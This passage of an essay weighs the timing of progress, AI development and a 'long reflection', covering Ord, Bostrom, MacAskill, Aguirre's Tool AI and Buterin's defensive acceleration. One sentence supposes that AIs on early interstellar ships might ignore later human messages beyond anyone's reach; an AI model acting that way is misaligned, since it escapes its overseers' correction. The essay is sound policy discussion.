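Ord imagines every kind of progress, including moral and political progress, moving forward by a year. Humanity then gains a valuable late year if the date of its end is fixed, but only skips a year if the end comes sooner too.

The date civilisation ends would be fixed if the cause were external, such as an asteroid or the death of the Sun. It would depend on progress if a future invention were fatal, or if civilisation used up its resources or was slowly stifled by its own bureaucracy. Ord compares faster progress in the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

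Ord suggests that economists have mostly missed the problem because their models assume that progress continues forever. In these models there is always another year to bring forward, so the loss never occurs. He finds this troublingly similar to a Ponzi scheme.

Progress can still be a good bet even if humanity will probably cause its own end. If the last year of history is worth ten times as much as this one, progress is worth betting on as long as the chance of a fixed end is above 10%. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress and stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad.

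Ord also disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner less than it seems. In his progress-dependent case, the danger comes from reaching a fatal technology, which is a transition risk, and skipping a year doesn't avoid the invention. In the simplest model of faster growth, the danger comes from the time people spend at each level, so skipping a year also skips that year's risk. At a risk of 0.2% a year, this makes the whole future about 0.2% more likely to happen. If all years are equally good, that is worth more than the lost year as long as people can otherwise expect more than 500 years to come.

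One objection to Ord's model is that histories with a fixed end probably contain most of the value. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably small, badly governed and short-lived, while one that lasts until an external cause ends it has probably spread widely. If so, people should choose the policy that works best in the second kind of history, which is to speed up progress.

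The argument needs a small correction, because advancing progress by a year removes only one early year if the end depends on progress, and adds only one late year if the end is fixed. The argument still has some force, since the late years of a civilisation spread across many worlds would be very valuable. But it could easily fail if a fixed end is unlikely enough, as the essay accepts. If a self-inflicted end is 15 times as likely as a fixed one, and late years are only ten times as good as early ones, advancing progress does more harm than good in expectation.

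The result also changes if the present year has negative value. Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives would want to skip that year, provided that progress will eventually end factory farming.

A more practical objection is that nobody can advance everything at once. Governments and donors can speed up vaccines or slow down weapons, but they can't advance science, law and morality together by exactly a year. Ord replies that his result still matters for such choices. If advancing everything would do harm, and advancing some parts would do good, then advancing only the remaining parts must do more harm than advancing everything. This is an argument for differential progress. He suggests that moral and institutional progress might be worth speeding up, and that technological and economic progress might even be worth delaying.

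### One urgent step, and the rest slowly

Gradualists can use the same idea to answer the flood wall objection. They can agree that the wall is urgent and that a wall nine-tenths built may be useless, without accepting that other changes should happen as quickly. People should take the urgent protective step first, keep it as small and reversible as they can, and let the deeper changes come slowly. This sacrifices little on the impersonal view, since a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long delay in settling space.

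The smallpox campaign fits this advice well. It moved fast and had one narrow aim. Nobody had to adopt new values or a new way of life, or speed up other reforms to match it. Stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting new diseases would also fit, because they reduce a danger without determining what kind of future people will have.

AI is a harder case for gradualists. MIRI expected that AI able to match people across most tasks would arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. If so, the urgent step of ending that period would require one of the deep changes that gradualists want to make slowly. A "minimal" system would still have to be powerful enough to protect the whole world from other powerful systems, and people might find many other uses for that power. Advancing only protective knowledge is also hard. Early nuclear physicists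 could not have foreseen everything that later researchers would do with their results.

Making the step reversible is also difficult, because a danger hasn't ended if people can easily bring it back. The United States and Russia kept samples of the smallpox virus for research, so there is a small chance that it could escape. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England.

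Gradualists can answer this by distinguishing the protection from the powers used to provide it. It would be foolish to let protection from smallpox expire, but sensible to limit the budget and term of an agency that hunts for outbreaks. That agency might need the power to search laboratories without warning, but it wouldn't need to decide what people may research for the next thousand years.

### Who holds the power afterwards?

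Ending smallpox gave nobody lasting power over anyone else. Once the virus was gone from the wild, most of the campaign's staff could move on to other work. Dangers that come from knowledge are different, because people can't eradicate what they know how to do. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Someone now has to watch for attempts to do the same with smallpox for as long as the knowledge exists. Likewise, whoever prevents everyone else from building a dangerous technology must keep doing so, and anyone powerful enough to do that could also impose their wishes on other matters.

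Governments faced this problem in 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international agency control all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its bombs once the agency was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first. Neither side was willing to trust the other, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians disagree about whether either government wanted a deal. But even a plan that might have made everyone safer was hard to accept when one country would have the only atomic bombs during the changeover.

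The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity may need a large change of course to become safer, but objects to getting the whole change from one act by one company, government or AI system. An organisation willing to attempt such an act has harmful effects before it acts, and these might outweigh the benefits or even prevent the act. For example, if rivals know that a laboratory plans to take control of a technology for everyone's good, they have a strong reason to get there first.

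MIRI saw part of this problem. It said that a project able to take the step would need trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, and later explained that this commitment includes the humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good. It also said in 2017 that no existing project met all its conditions. But good intentions at the start are weak protection, because the people in charge may change their minds and will eventually hand over to others.

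Dividing the power is a more promising safeguard. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international body control access to powerful computers and AI models, while individual states keep their own means of stopping dangerous projects. If the body tried to dominate everyone, the states could resist it. But in extreme cases those means include acting alone, so the arrangement guards against tyranny partly by keeping some risk of conflict.

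Concentration can sometimes make people safer, too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must choose between speed and safety, and finds that merging competitors improves welfare in some circumstances. With fewer competitors, firms may feel less pressure to cut corners, but fewer people may be able to object if the winner misuses its position.

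Binder's model can include this danger, because a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Suppose there is a 5% chance that whoever takes the step will rule badly forever, and that waiting alone doesn't reduce that chance. With a background risk of 0.2% a year and the same technical risk as before, the best wait grows only from 18 years to 19, but the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe falls from 94% to 89%. More technical research can't recover those five points, so people would have to change who takes the step and under what limits.

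Negotiating such limits takes time, but extra time near the best date does little net harm, because technical safety keeps improving meanwhile. In this example, ten more years of negotiation would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of tyranny from 5% to below about 4.5%. If the background risk were 0.7% a year, those ten years would have to cut the chance of tyranny to about 3%.

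## Can cures and growth come fast while deeper changes come slowly?

When critics point out that delay causes deaths, gradualists mainly reply that people should hurry the changes they already want and understand, such as cures and higher incomes, and slow only those that would alter their values or that nobody could undo. If the two kinds of change can be separated that cleanly, patients lose little in a gradualist world.

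### From safer sequences to defensive acceleration

The idea of differential progress goes back to a 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom argued in it that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential but can influence which technologies come first. He called this differential technological development. For example, nanotechnology might one day let people build swarms of destructive microscopic machines, and he wanted defences in place before many groups could attack with them.

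His test was safety, so a technology that transformed what people care about could pass it if it didn't threaten their survival. Gradualists also need a test for effects on values. That test is much harder to apply because people disagree about which changes in values are losses.

The idea reached a wider audience in November 2023, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) describes it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted much faster technological progress. Buterin agrees that even a decade of delay does enormous harm, and he is uneasy about slowing a single sector, because sectors depend on each other. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed. He proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to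 attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. The d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential.

Buterin also asked people online whether they would rather have a dangerous technology controlled by a monopoly or delayed by ten years. He ran the poll on three platforms with three different monopolists, and large majorities always chose the delay.

Part of Buterin's optimism comes from the way people have repaired earlier damage. Governments cleaned up city smog, and an international treaty stopped the destruction of the ozone layer. But these harms built up over years while people looked for remedies, and a technology that kills everyone leaves no time to invent a better version. Buterin (2025) accepts that AI is different, and in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* he keeps in reserve a way to cut the world's available computing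 power by 90% or more for a year or two if the danger became acute. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, adds that progress sometimes means restricting a technology or giving it up.

Defensive acceleration has also attracted investors. One start-up programme pays people's living costs for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, promoted the programme with its interview of Buterin.

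Without such efforts, AI may produce the opposite of the order gradualists want. AI advances fastest in fields with checkable answers, and nobody has a set of correct answers for ethics. With persuasion, too, it is much easier to measure whether a message changed someone's mind than whether the change was justified.

### Tools in place of superintelligence

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, applies the same approach to AI itself. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, distinguishes between an AI system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a simple chatbot is general but neither very capable nor independent. Aguirre would let companies build systems that are strong in one of these properties and, with great care, two. He would use legal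 caps on computing power and strict liability for developers to stop companies from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans.

Aguirre calls what remains Tool AI and thinks it could provide almost everything people want. Medicine already has many researchers, so it needs better instruments for them more than it needs replacements. Tools may be enough for fast growth too. The economist Michael Webb, whom Aguirre quotes, thought GPT-4-generation models were enough to power 20 or 30 years of very strong growth, even if nobody trained a larger one. His forecast is hard to test because companies have since trained larger models.

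Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is much too optimistic about ageing. If tools took 20 years longer than superintelligence to end it, the delay would lead to the deaths of more than a billion people, about one in seven of those now alive.

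In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would keep generality but give up autonomy. It would have broad knowledge of the world and answer questions about it, but have no goals of its own. In the 2026 discussion of Bostrom's paper on timing, one reader called the choice between superintelligence and stagnation a false dichotomy. The reader wanted AI that helps people reason and coordinate, because each gain in wisdom would make them less likely to take a badly judged gamble.

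It may be hard to keep AI tools separate from agents. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. A self-driving car, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world to drive safely, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Meanwhile, companies have kept increasing all three properties together.

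Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that they had reversed software they normally used to avoid toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system strictly even if it were narrow and passive. So replacing general AI with specialised AI reduces the danger of losing control, but people must still decide which specialised tools are safe.

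### Four changes, sorted

The table uses four examples to show how well changes can be sorted into fast and slow: a malaria vaccine, an end to extreme poverty, a halt to ageing and the copying of minds into computers. It assumes that each succeeds completely.

| Change | Deaths prevented per year | Can people undo it? | Effect on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria vaccine | Up to 0.7 million | Yes, by stopping vaccination | Small |
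| End of extreme poverty | Perhaps 1 to 3 million | Yes, but hardly anyone would want to | Large but familiar |
| Halt to ageing | About 56 million | Only by letting people age and die | Large and unfamiliar |
| Copying minds | Anywhere from none to nearly all | Only by deleting the copies | Possibly total |

The figure for poverty is a rough guess. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, and about 4 million of them would live if their death rates matched those in rich countries. But an income just above $3 a day would prevent only some of those deaths.

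The malaria vaccine is an easy case for moving fast. People have used vaccines for two centuries, and doctors can stop using one that proves harmful. WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine for wide use in 2021, 34 years after scientists created it. In pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, deaths from all causes fell by 13% among young children old enough to receive it. It is hard to think of anything people learned about their values during those 34 years that justified the delay.

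Ending poverty changes people much more. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than one each in 2023, and growing rich was a large part of the reason. Work, marriage and religion also changed within two generations. But poor people can see how richer people live, and many have relatives who already live that way. Blackford worried that nobody has seen anyone live with radical enhancement, and this worry hardly applies to refrigerators or secondary schools. A gradualist therefore has good reason to want fast growth in poor countries, although growth of 20% a year would leave people much less time to adapt than South Koreans had.

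Copying minds clearly belongs among the changes that can come slowly, because delaying it would sacrifice little that anyone can count on. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy of a dead person would be that person or only someone very similar, so the technology might prevent no deaths at all. It would also raise questions that no society has faced, such as how many votes a person with a thousand copies should have. And it is far off. In 2024, researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

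A cure for ageing would also be one of the deeper changes. Halting ageing would prevent about 80 times as many deaths as a malaria vaccine, so it should come first. But careers, inheritance and prison sentences are all designed for lives of about eighty years, and a dictator who didn't age might rule for centuries. Even science seems to benefit from turnover. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that when eminent life scientists died prematurely, researchers who hadn't worked with them began publishing markedly more in the dead scientists' fields.

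Separating cures from deeper changes doesn't help much. Almost everyone wants cures for heart disease, cancer and dementia, and few people would ask a patient to wait for a public debate about longevity. But a medicine that prevented all three by keeping tissues young would also halt ageing. Most of the Americans who told Pew they wouldn't choose to live to 120 would presumably still accept a cure for each disease that would otherwise kill them before then.

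The conflict is less severe than it looks, because the deaths could stop long before the strangest effects appeared. No one alive has reached 120, so nobody could turn 200 for at least 80 years. Governments would have decades to rewrite the rules on pensions and inheritance. But some effects would come sooner. People who expected to live for centuries might put off having children, and 80-year-olds with the health of 30-year-olds might keep their jobs.

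Going back would be much harder. Individuals could stop taking the treatment, but a society that regretted ending ageing after fifty years could restore ageing only by letting billions of people grow old and die against their will. A sensible gradualist might therefore speed up the medicine but put precautions in place before it arrives. For example, legislatures could set term limits for offices now held for life while the trials were still running, without delaying anyone's treatment.

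### How better medicine makes waiting cheaper

A medical breakthrough would also make it easier to wait for everything else. Bostrom asks what would happen if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Suppose they then waited 50 years to launch superintelligence, so that researchers could make it very safe. They would face five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it:

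5 + (45 × 0.1) = 9.5 years' worth of today's risk.

At the current rate of 63 million deaths a year, that is about 600 million deaths instead of more than 3 billion. Even before the breakthrough arrived, the prospect of it would change the best launch date, because people who expect to live longer can be more patient.

The sum generously assumes that everyone gets the treatment at once and that slowing ageing by 90% also cuts the risk of death by 90%. If the treatment instead spread evenly over the 20 years after its arrival, the 50-year wait would be equivalent to 18.5 years at today's risk. And if ageing literally slowed tenfold, an 80-year-old's risk of death would stay at roughly 5% a year, so nine in ten 80-year-olds would still die during the remaining 45 years. Bostrom says only that most people could expect to survive. For the old to benefit as much as the young, the medicine would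 have to make them biologically younger.

Bostrom also includes falling death rates in his model of a pause after developers have built a system they could launch. In the scenario below, building it takes five years, during which the risk that a launch kills everyone falls by 5% a year. Safety research then moves very fast for a while before slowing down. The death rate changes when the system is ready, and people discount future years at 3% except in the last column.

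| Launch risk today | Best pause if the death rate stays the same | If it doubles | If it falls to 1 in 1,400 | Same fall, with discounting at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | none | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 1.3 years | 13.6 years | 29.4 years |

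When the launch risk is 20% or less, a 97% fall in the death rate lengthens the best pause by at most a few months, unless people discount less. One reason is that many of the best pauses still end when safety progress slows, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The other is impatience, which leads people to discount the future by 3% a year both before and after the breakthrough. Deaths take away about another 2.5% of the future's value for each year of waiting before the breakthrough, and 0.07% afterwards, so the total yearly loss falls only from 5.5% to about 3.1%.

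The modest result depends heavily on the discount rate. In Bostrom's first timing model, which has no discounting, if launch risk falls by 10% a year, cutting the yearly risk of death from 1 in 40 to 1 in 400 lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost 24 years when launch risk starts at 20%, and from nine years to 32 when it starts at 50%. For gradualists who think a good year is worth as much later as now, a medical breakthrough can therefore justify a much longer wait than Bostrom's later tables suggest.

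Bostrom points out that a launch might make life better as well as longer, so people might want to launch fairly soon even if they had stopped dying altogether. But he told a reader that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

He doesn't expect that safety to arrive in time, since trials and distribution take years. Meanwhile, AI systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start wars, so he thinks death rates, if they changed suddenly around then, would be more likely to rise. But if trials delay the treatments that specialised AI discovers, they may also delay those from a superintelligence, unless it can find a safe way to do without trials.

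Some readers suggested cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would make waiting less harmful, and he thinks there is some chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone signs up, and nobody has revived a preserved person.

### Can medicine do without general AI?

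AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known evidence that cures and growth can come fast while deeper changes come slowly. By 2022 it had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Aguirre, developing AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as developing GPT-4.

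Specialised systems have also reached patients. Since 2021, WHO has recommended software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which is useful in clinics without a radiologist. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial's results published in 2026 showed 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings, though chance could explain that difference.

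New drugs are a harder test. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, and to design a drug that acts on that target. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and only larger trials can show whether the drug helps people live longer.

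General models have mostly contributed ideas. Google's "AI co-scientist", built on its Gemini model, suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. It also proposed an explanation, within two days, of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent years establishing the same explanation and hadn't yet published it, although their earlier papers contained some clues.

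Some of the most relevant work falls between narrow tools and general models. In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company working on longer lifespans, made a narrow tool by training a small version of a general model further on biological data. They used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, a possible route to rejuvenation. In laboratory tests, cells given the new proteins showed more than 50 times the usual level of some early signs of this change. AlphaFold also relies on attention, a technique that computer scientists first developed for machine translation.

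Gradualists who want to speed up one field and hold back its neighbours face a problem. Ord notes that the areas left behind may hold back the ones that advance. A gradualist can answer that researchers would still be free to use what general AI research has already produced, and that applying it will take decades more work. That seems right for the many diseases where trials are the bottleneck. It is less convincing for ageing, because nobody yet knows which treatments to test, and more advanced general AI might help find them.

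Whether the specialised route is better depends on how much longer it would take and how much danger it would avoid. Someone who misses the end of ageing loses about the same very long life whether they are 20 or 80, so we can reasonably count deaths alone. If specialised AI ended ageing five years later than superintelligence would, about 280 million more people would die, or 3.4% of those now alive. If it took 20 years longer, the figure would be about 14%. For people now alive, the slower route is therefore better if it lowers the chance of everyone being killed by more than 3.4 percentage points for a five-year delay, or more than 14 for a 20-year delay. Many of the risk estimates in this debate lie between those numbers, so a gradualist's answer depends on forecasts about both medicine and AI.

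Bostrom hopes that AI short of full superintelligence will speed up longevity medicine, and he treats this as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible. Gradualists who want fast cures have the same reason not to stop too early. But a late pause means stopping when the systems are most powerful and the companies closest to launching them have the most to gain by continuing.

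## Is a long period of reflection worth its price?

The longest pause in this debate would come after the gravest dangers had passed. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's three-phase plan for humanity. People first reduce existential risk and build safeguards to keep it low. In the second phase, the long reflection, they work out what kind of future would be best. They wait until the reflection is over to start creating that future, for example by settling other galaxies.

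MacAskill, who was promoting a long reflection by 2018, argues from past moral mistakes. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, because he believed that some people could live well only if others were slaves. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad. We can correct them while they are confined to Earth, but they may be permanent once they have spread across thousands of galaxies. He imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compared this to spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is closer to seven hours of an eighty-year life, which is still a short time.

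Ord's version is less strict than the name suggests. People would need to be confident about the broad shape of a good future before each step that could permanently settle large parts of it, but they wouldn't need a final answer. Most other progress would continue. Ord mentions the Renaissance as a model because its intellectual projects lasted for centuries.

### From a million years to a few weeks

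In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Hanson (2021) quotes the lengths proposed by then. Ord suggested centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford perhaps tens of thousands of years, the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions, and MacAskill perhaps a million. They were probably claiming that reflection would be worth that much time if it needed it, rather than forecasting that it would take that long.

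More recent estimates are much shorter. Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) reports that some people now take seriously the idea of a reflection lasting only weeks, with many very fast AIs doing most of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI-assisted reflection might eventually achieve more in a few years than people alone could in 1,000.

But the speed of thought may not be what limits reflection. MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell a superintelligence to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI supply the arguments while people judge them, at least at first. In that case people would set the pace, and someone who has to give up a lifelong belief may need years, however quickly an AI finds the argument against it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has imagined human deliberation taking ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though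 he isn't sure people would get that long. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, so they may first need a long process to fix their own flaws, and that this process might fail.

### The price in galaxies

If one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year, reflecting for 10,000 years would lose about one part in 500,000 of them. Suppose that without reflecting, people would use the galaxies in a way that achieved 10% of what was possible. Raising that to 10.00002% would make up for the lost galaxies.

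Christiano roughly estimates a higher loss, about a billionth of all value per year. Even at that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose only one part in 100,000 of that value.

People might avoid most of this loss by sending the ships first and finishing the debate later. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take about 25,000 years longer than a radio message to reach the nearest large galaxy. People could therefore debate for 10,000 years after the launch, and their conclusions, sent by radio, would still arrive before the ship.

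Christiano thinks such schemes are unlikely, although he agrees that settling space probably doesn't require a pause. He thinks speed matters mainly for nearby stars, where whoever arrives first might claim everything. He also expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space, so early agreements could protect the shares of people who wanted to think for longer. Without such agreements, early ships would be dangerous, because their crews or AIs might ignore the message and nobody could catch them.

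Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by MacAskill, suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, with an exception for science. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a treaty signed now could be a mistake if superintelligence would later help people write a better one.

### What a better choice could be worth

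The case for reflection depends on how much better the final choice could be. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that most of the room for improvement lies in the quality of the future, rather than in the chance of having one. For illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best that people could feasibly achieve. Removing all the risk would then add

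0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best future's value.

Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk alone, would add

0.8 × 90% = 72%,

which is 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views, but he can't measure them. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of its potential, and later raised this to between 5% and 10%. Nobody knows how easy it is to improve the future, so he doesn't claim that this should come before preventing extinction. The two seem to him roughly similar in priority.

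Even so, this is a large change from Bostrom's advice to concentrate on existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that such advice would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. They think many lie in between, and that people could lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power this century.

Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would already achieve most of what matters should expect a long reflection to add less. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, MacAskill's co-author warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one would be barren. It could still be far better than the world today.

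As with other delays in settling space, the risk of disaster in the meantime matters far more than the lost galaxies. Suppose that waiting in the solar system carries a one in a million chance of existential catastrophe each year, about Ord's estimate for natural disasters, and that spreading out immediately would remove that risk. The last column of the table shows how good the future would have to become to make up for both this risk and the lost galaxies, if it would otherwise be 10% as good as possible.

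| Length of reflection | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Chance of catastrophe while waiting | Quality needed to repay both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0001% |
| 300 years | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 3,300 | 10.003% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1% | 10.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 63% | 27% |

Reflecting for a few centuries seems to lose little, but reflecting for a million years would be reckless unless people had reduced the risk to humanity far below its natural level. This is why MacAskill wants the risk to be "basically zero" before the reflection begins.

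### What the living would pay

None of these calculations includes the people who die during the period of reflection. If medicine also had to wait, and it could otherwise have ended ageing, about a million people it would have saved would die each week, so even a few weeks of reflection would mean millions of deaths. For people now alive, pausing medicine for 150 years would be almost the same as banning it for ever. The person-affecting view therefore rules out such a pause, even if the impersonal view can treat it as a small loss.

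Ord and MacAskill don't propose this. Ord wants most progress to continue, and MacAskill has said that humanity might deal with poverty before the reflection, which would begin with far better technology than we have. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, a "viatopia", which is a state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance and scientific knowledge.

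This answer protects patients, but it gives gradualists less than they might expect. If the reflection begins only after people have superintelligence and perhaps much longer lives, several of the deepest changes will already have happened, and people would judge them with values those changes had altered. One commenter on Aldred's list suggests that humanity should perhaps pause AI and reflect, even if only briefly, before going further. That would be closer to what gradualists want, but it could delay the cures that AI might bring.

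Ord's rule about irreversible steps also leaves hard cases, such as ending ageing. If that counts as an irreversible step, dying people would have to wait. If it doesn't, one of the largest changes in human history could go ahead during the reflection.

### Hanson's fear of a world that never moves on

Hanson thinks the proposal badly underestimates what it would take to keep options open. Most irreversible changes come from many small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from a single decision that a government could forbid. For example, nobody decided that the world's scientists should publish in English, but switching to another language now would be enormously expensive. Such changes can transform a society within a few decades.

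Preventing them for centuries would require far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says such a system would deserve to be called a world government. After generations in a static society devoted to discussing values, many people would also come to see that way of life as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Ord's supporters reply that the reflection wouldn't stop all change, only steps that might be major and permanent mistakes. People could still do things that were minor or clearly good. MacAskill also wants new global institutions to expire unless governments renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, and Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and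 started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

These replies deal with a ban on space settlement better than with slow drift. A government can see a starship being built, but it can't see when a language or a form of family life becomes impossible to restore. Society may still drift into a state it can't leave if the rules cover only dramatic steps, and extending them to drift would require something like the government Hanson fears. An expiry date helps only if people still want to let the rules lapse, and Hanson expects them to stop wanting that.

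Part of the disagreement is about values. He has said that he would prefer an unregulated future of competing minds copied into computers to an eternal reflection, and many of his critics find that future horrifying. Some of them answer that even an eternal reflection would be better than extinction. That is true, but the reflection is supposed to start only after the danger of extinction has almost gone, so the fair comparison is with a world that is already safe and free to change.

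If there were a 1% chance that the regime would last for ever, as Hanson fears, and waste nearly all of humanity's potential, the expected loss would be about 5,000 times that from the galaxies lost in 10,000 years. Reflection could still be worthwhile, but only if it made the future at least 1% better.

### Would people think worse without growth?

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), Larks accepts that more thought about ethics would be good but doubts that a world without growth would provide it. Companies that misunderstand their customers lose money, and countries that misunderstand their enemies may lose wars. Engineering also trains people to follow an argument and change their minds when something fails. Without these pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because people punish anyone who doubts them.

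A society without growth would also turn people against each other. People could become richer only at someone else's expense, and a good way to get more would be to persuade others that you deserve it. People would then use moral arguments to compete for resources, choosing their conclusions in advance.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests that migration could provide a test, since people would move to the societies that suited them best. The essay finds two problems. A society might be pleasant only because it lives off others, for example by having few children and relying on immigrants raised in other countries. MacAskill also wants to stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, which might mean capping the population of the most popular countries and so preventing people from moving to the places they liked best.

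Growth needn't stop during a long reflection, and the essay accepts that the proposal doesn't clearly require it to. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 1,000 years to go from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using all the Sun's energy. The economy could therefore keep growing through a reflection of a few centuries without anyone leaving the solar system.

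But MacAskill also wants to delay the large-scale use of resources within the solar system, because a country that seized them first could outgrow all the others. A fair agreement to share these resources might allow growth without letting one country dominate, but governments would have to negotiate it before the period of reflection and enforce it throughout.

Fast growth can't last 10,000 years, whether or not there is a long reflection. Growth of 2% a year for that long would multiply the economy by 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In that time, even ships travelling at the speed of light couldn't cross the Milky Way. If people reason well only while their economies are growing, any civilisation that lasts will eventually stop reasoning well, which is a reason to do the important thinking early, while growth continues.

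A reflection that lasted only a few years would avoid stagnation, but it might still reach false conclusions because nobody tested them against the world. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* points out that every step in a chain of reasoning could be wrong, so a long, untested chain will probably contain a serious error. The commenter would prefer that people reflect while they expand into space. But small experiments on Earth could provide some of the same evidence as expansion, and they would be easier to reverse than settling a galaxy.

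### Would everyone reach the same answer?

MacAskill hoped in 2018 that well-informed people with plenty of time would come to agree, at least if there was a correct answer to find. He and Moorhouse are now much more doubtful. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral views to people who set out from the same spot in different directions, and who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People today agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for.

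Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, those truths may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them, even with a superintelligent adviser. The adviser might find them as hard to explain as online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest. If there are no such truths, they see little reason for people with different starting points to reach the same moral views. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of minds should have them.

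Supporters of reflection can reply that it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't produce agreement. If we had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, we might have taken slavery with us, and if we did it today, we might take factory farming. Avoiding one mistake of that size would justify thousands of years of delay. This is a good reply, provided that reflection is more likely to remove such mistakes than to add new ones.

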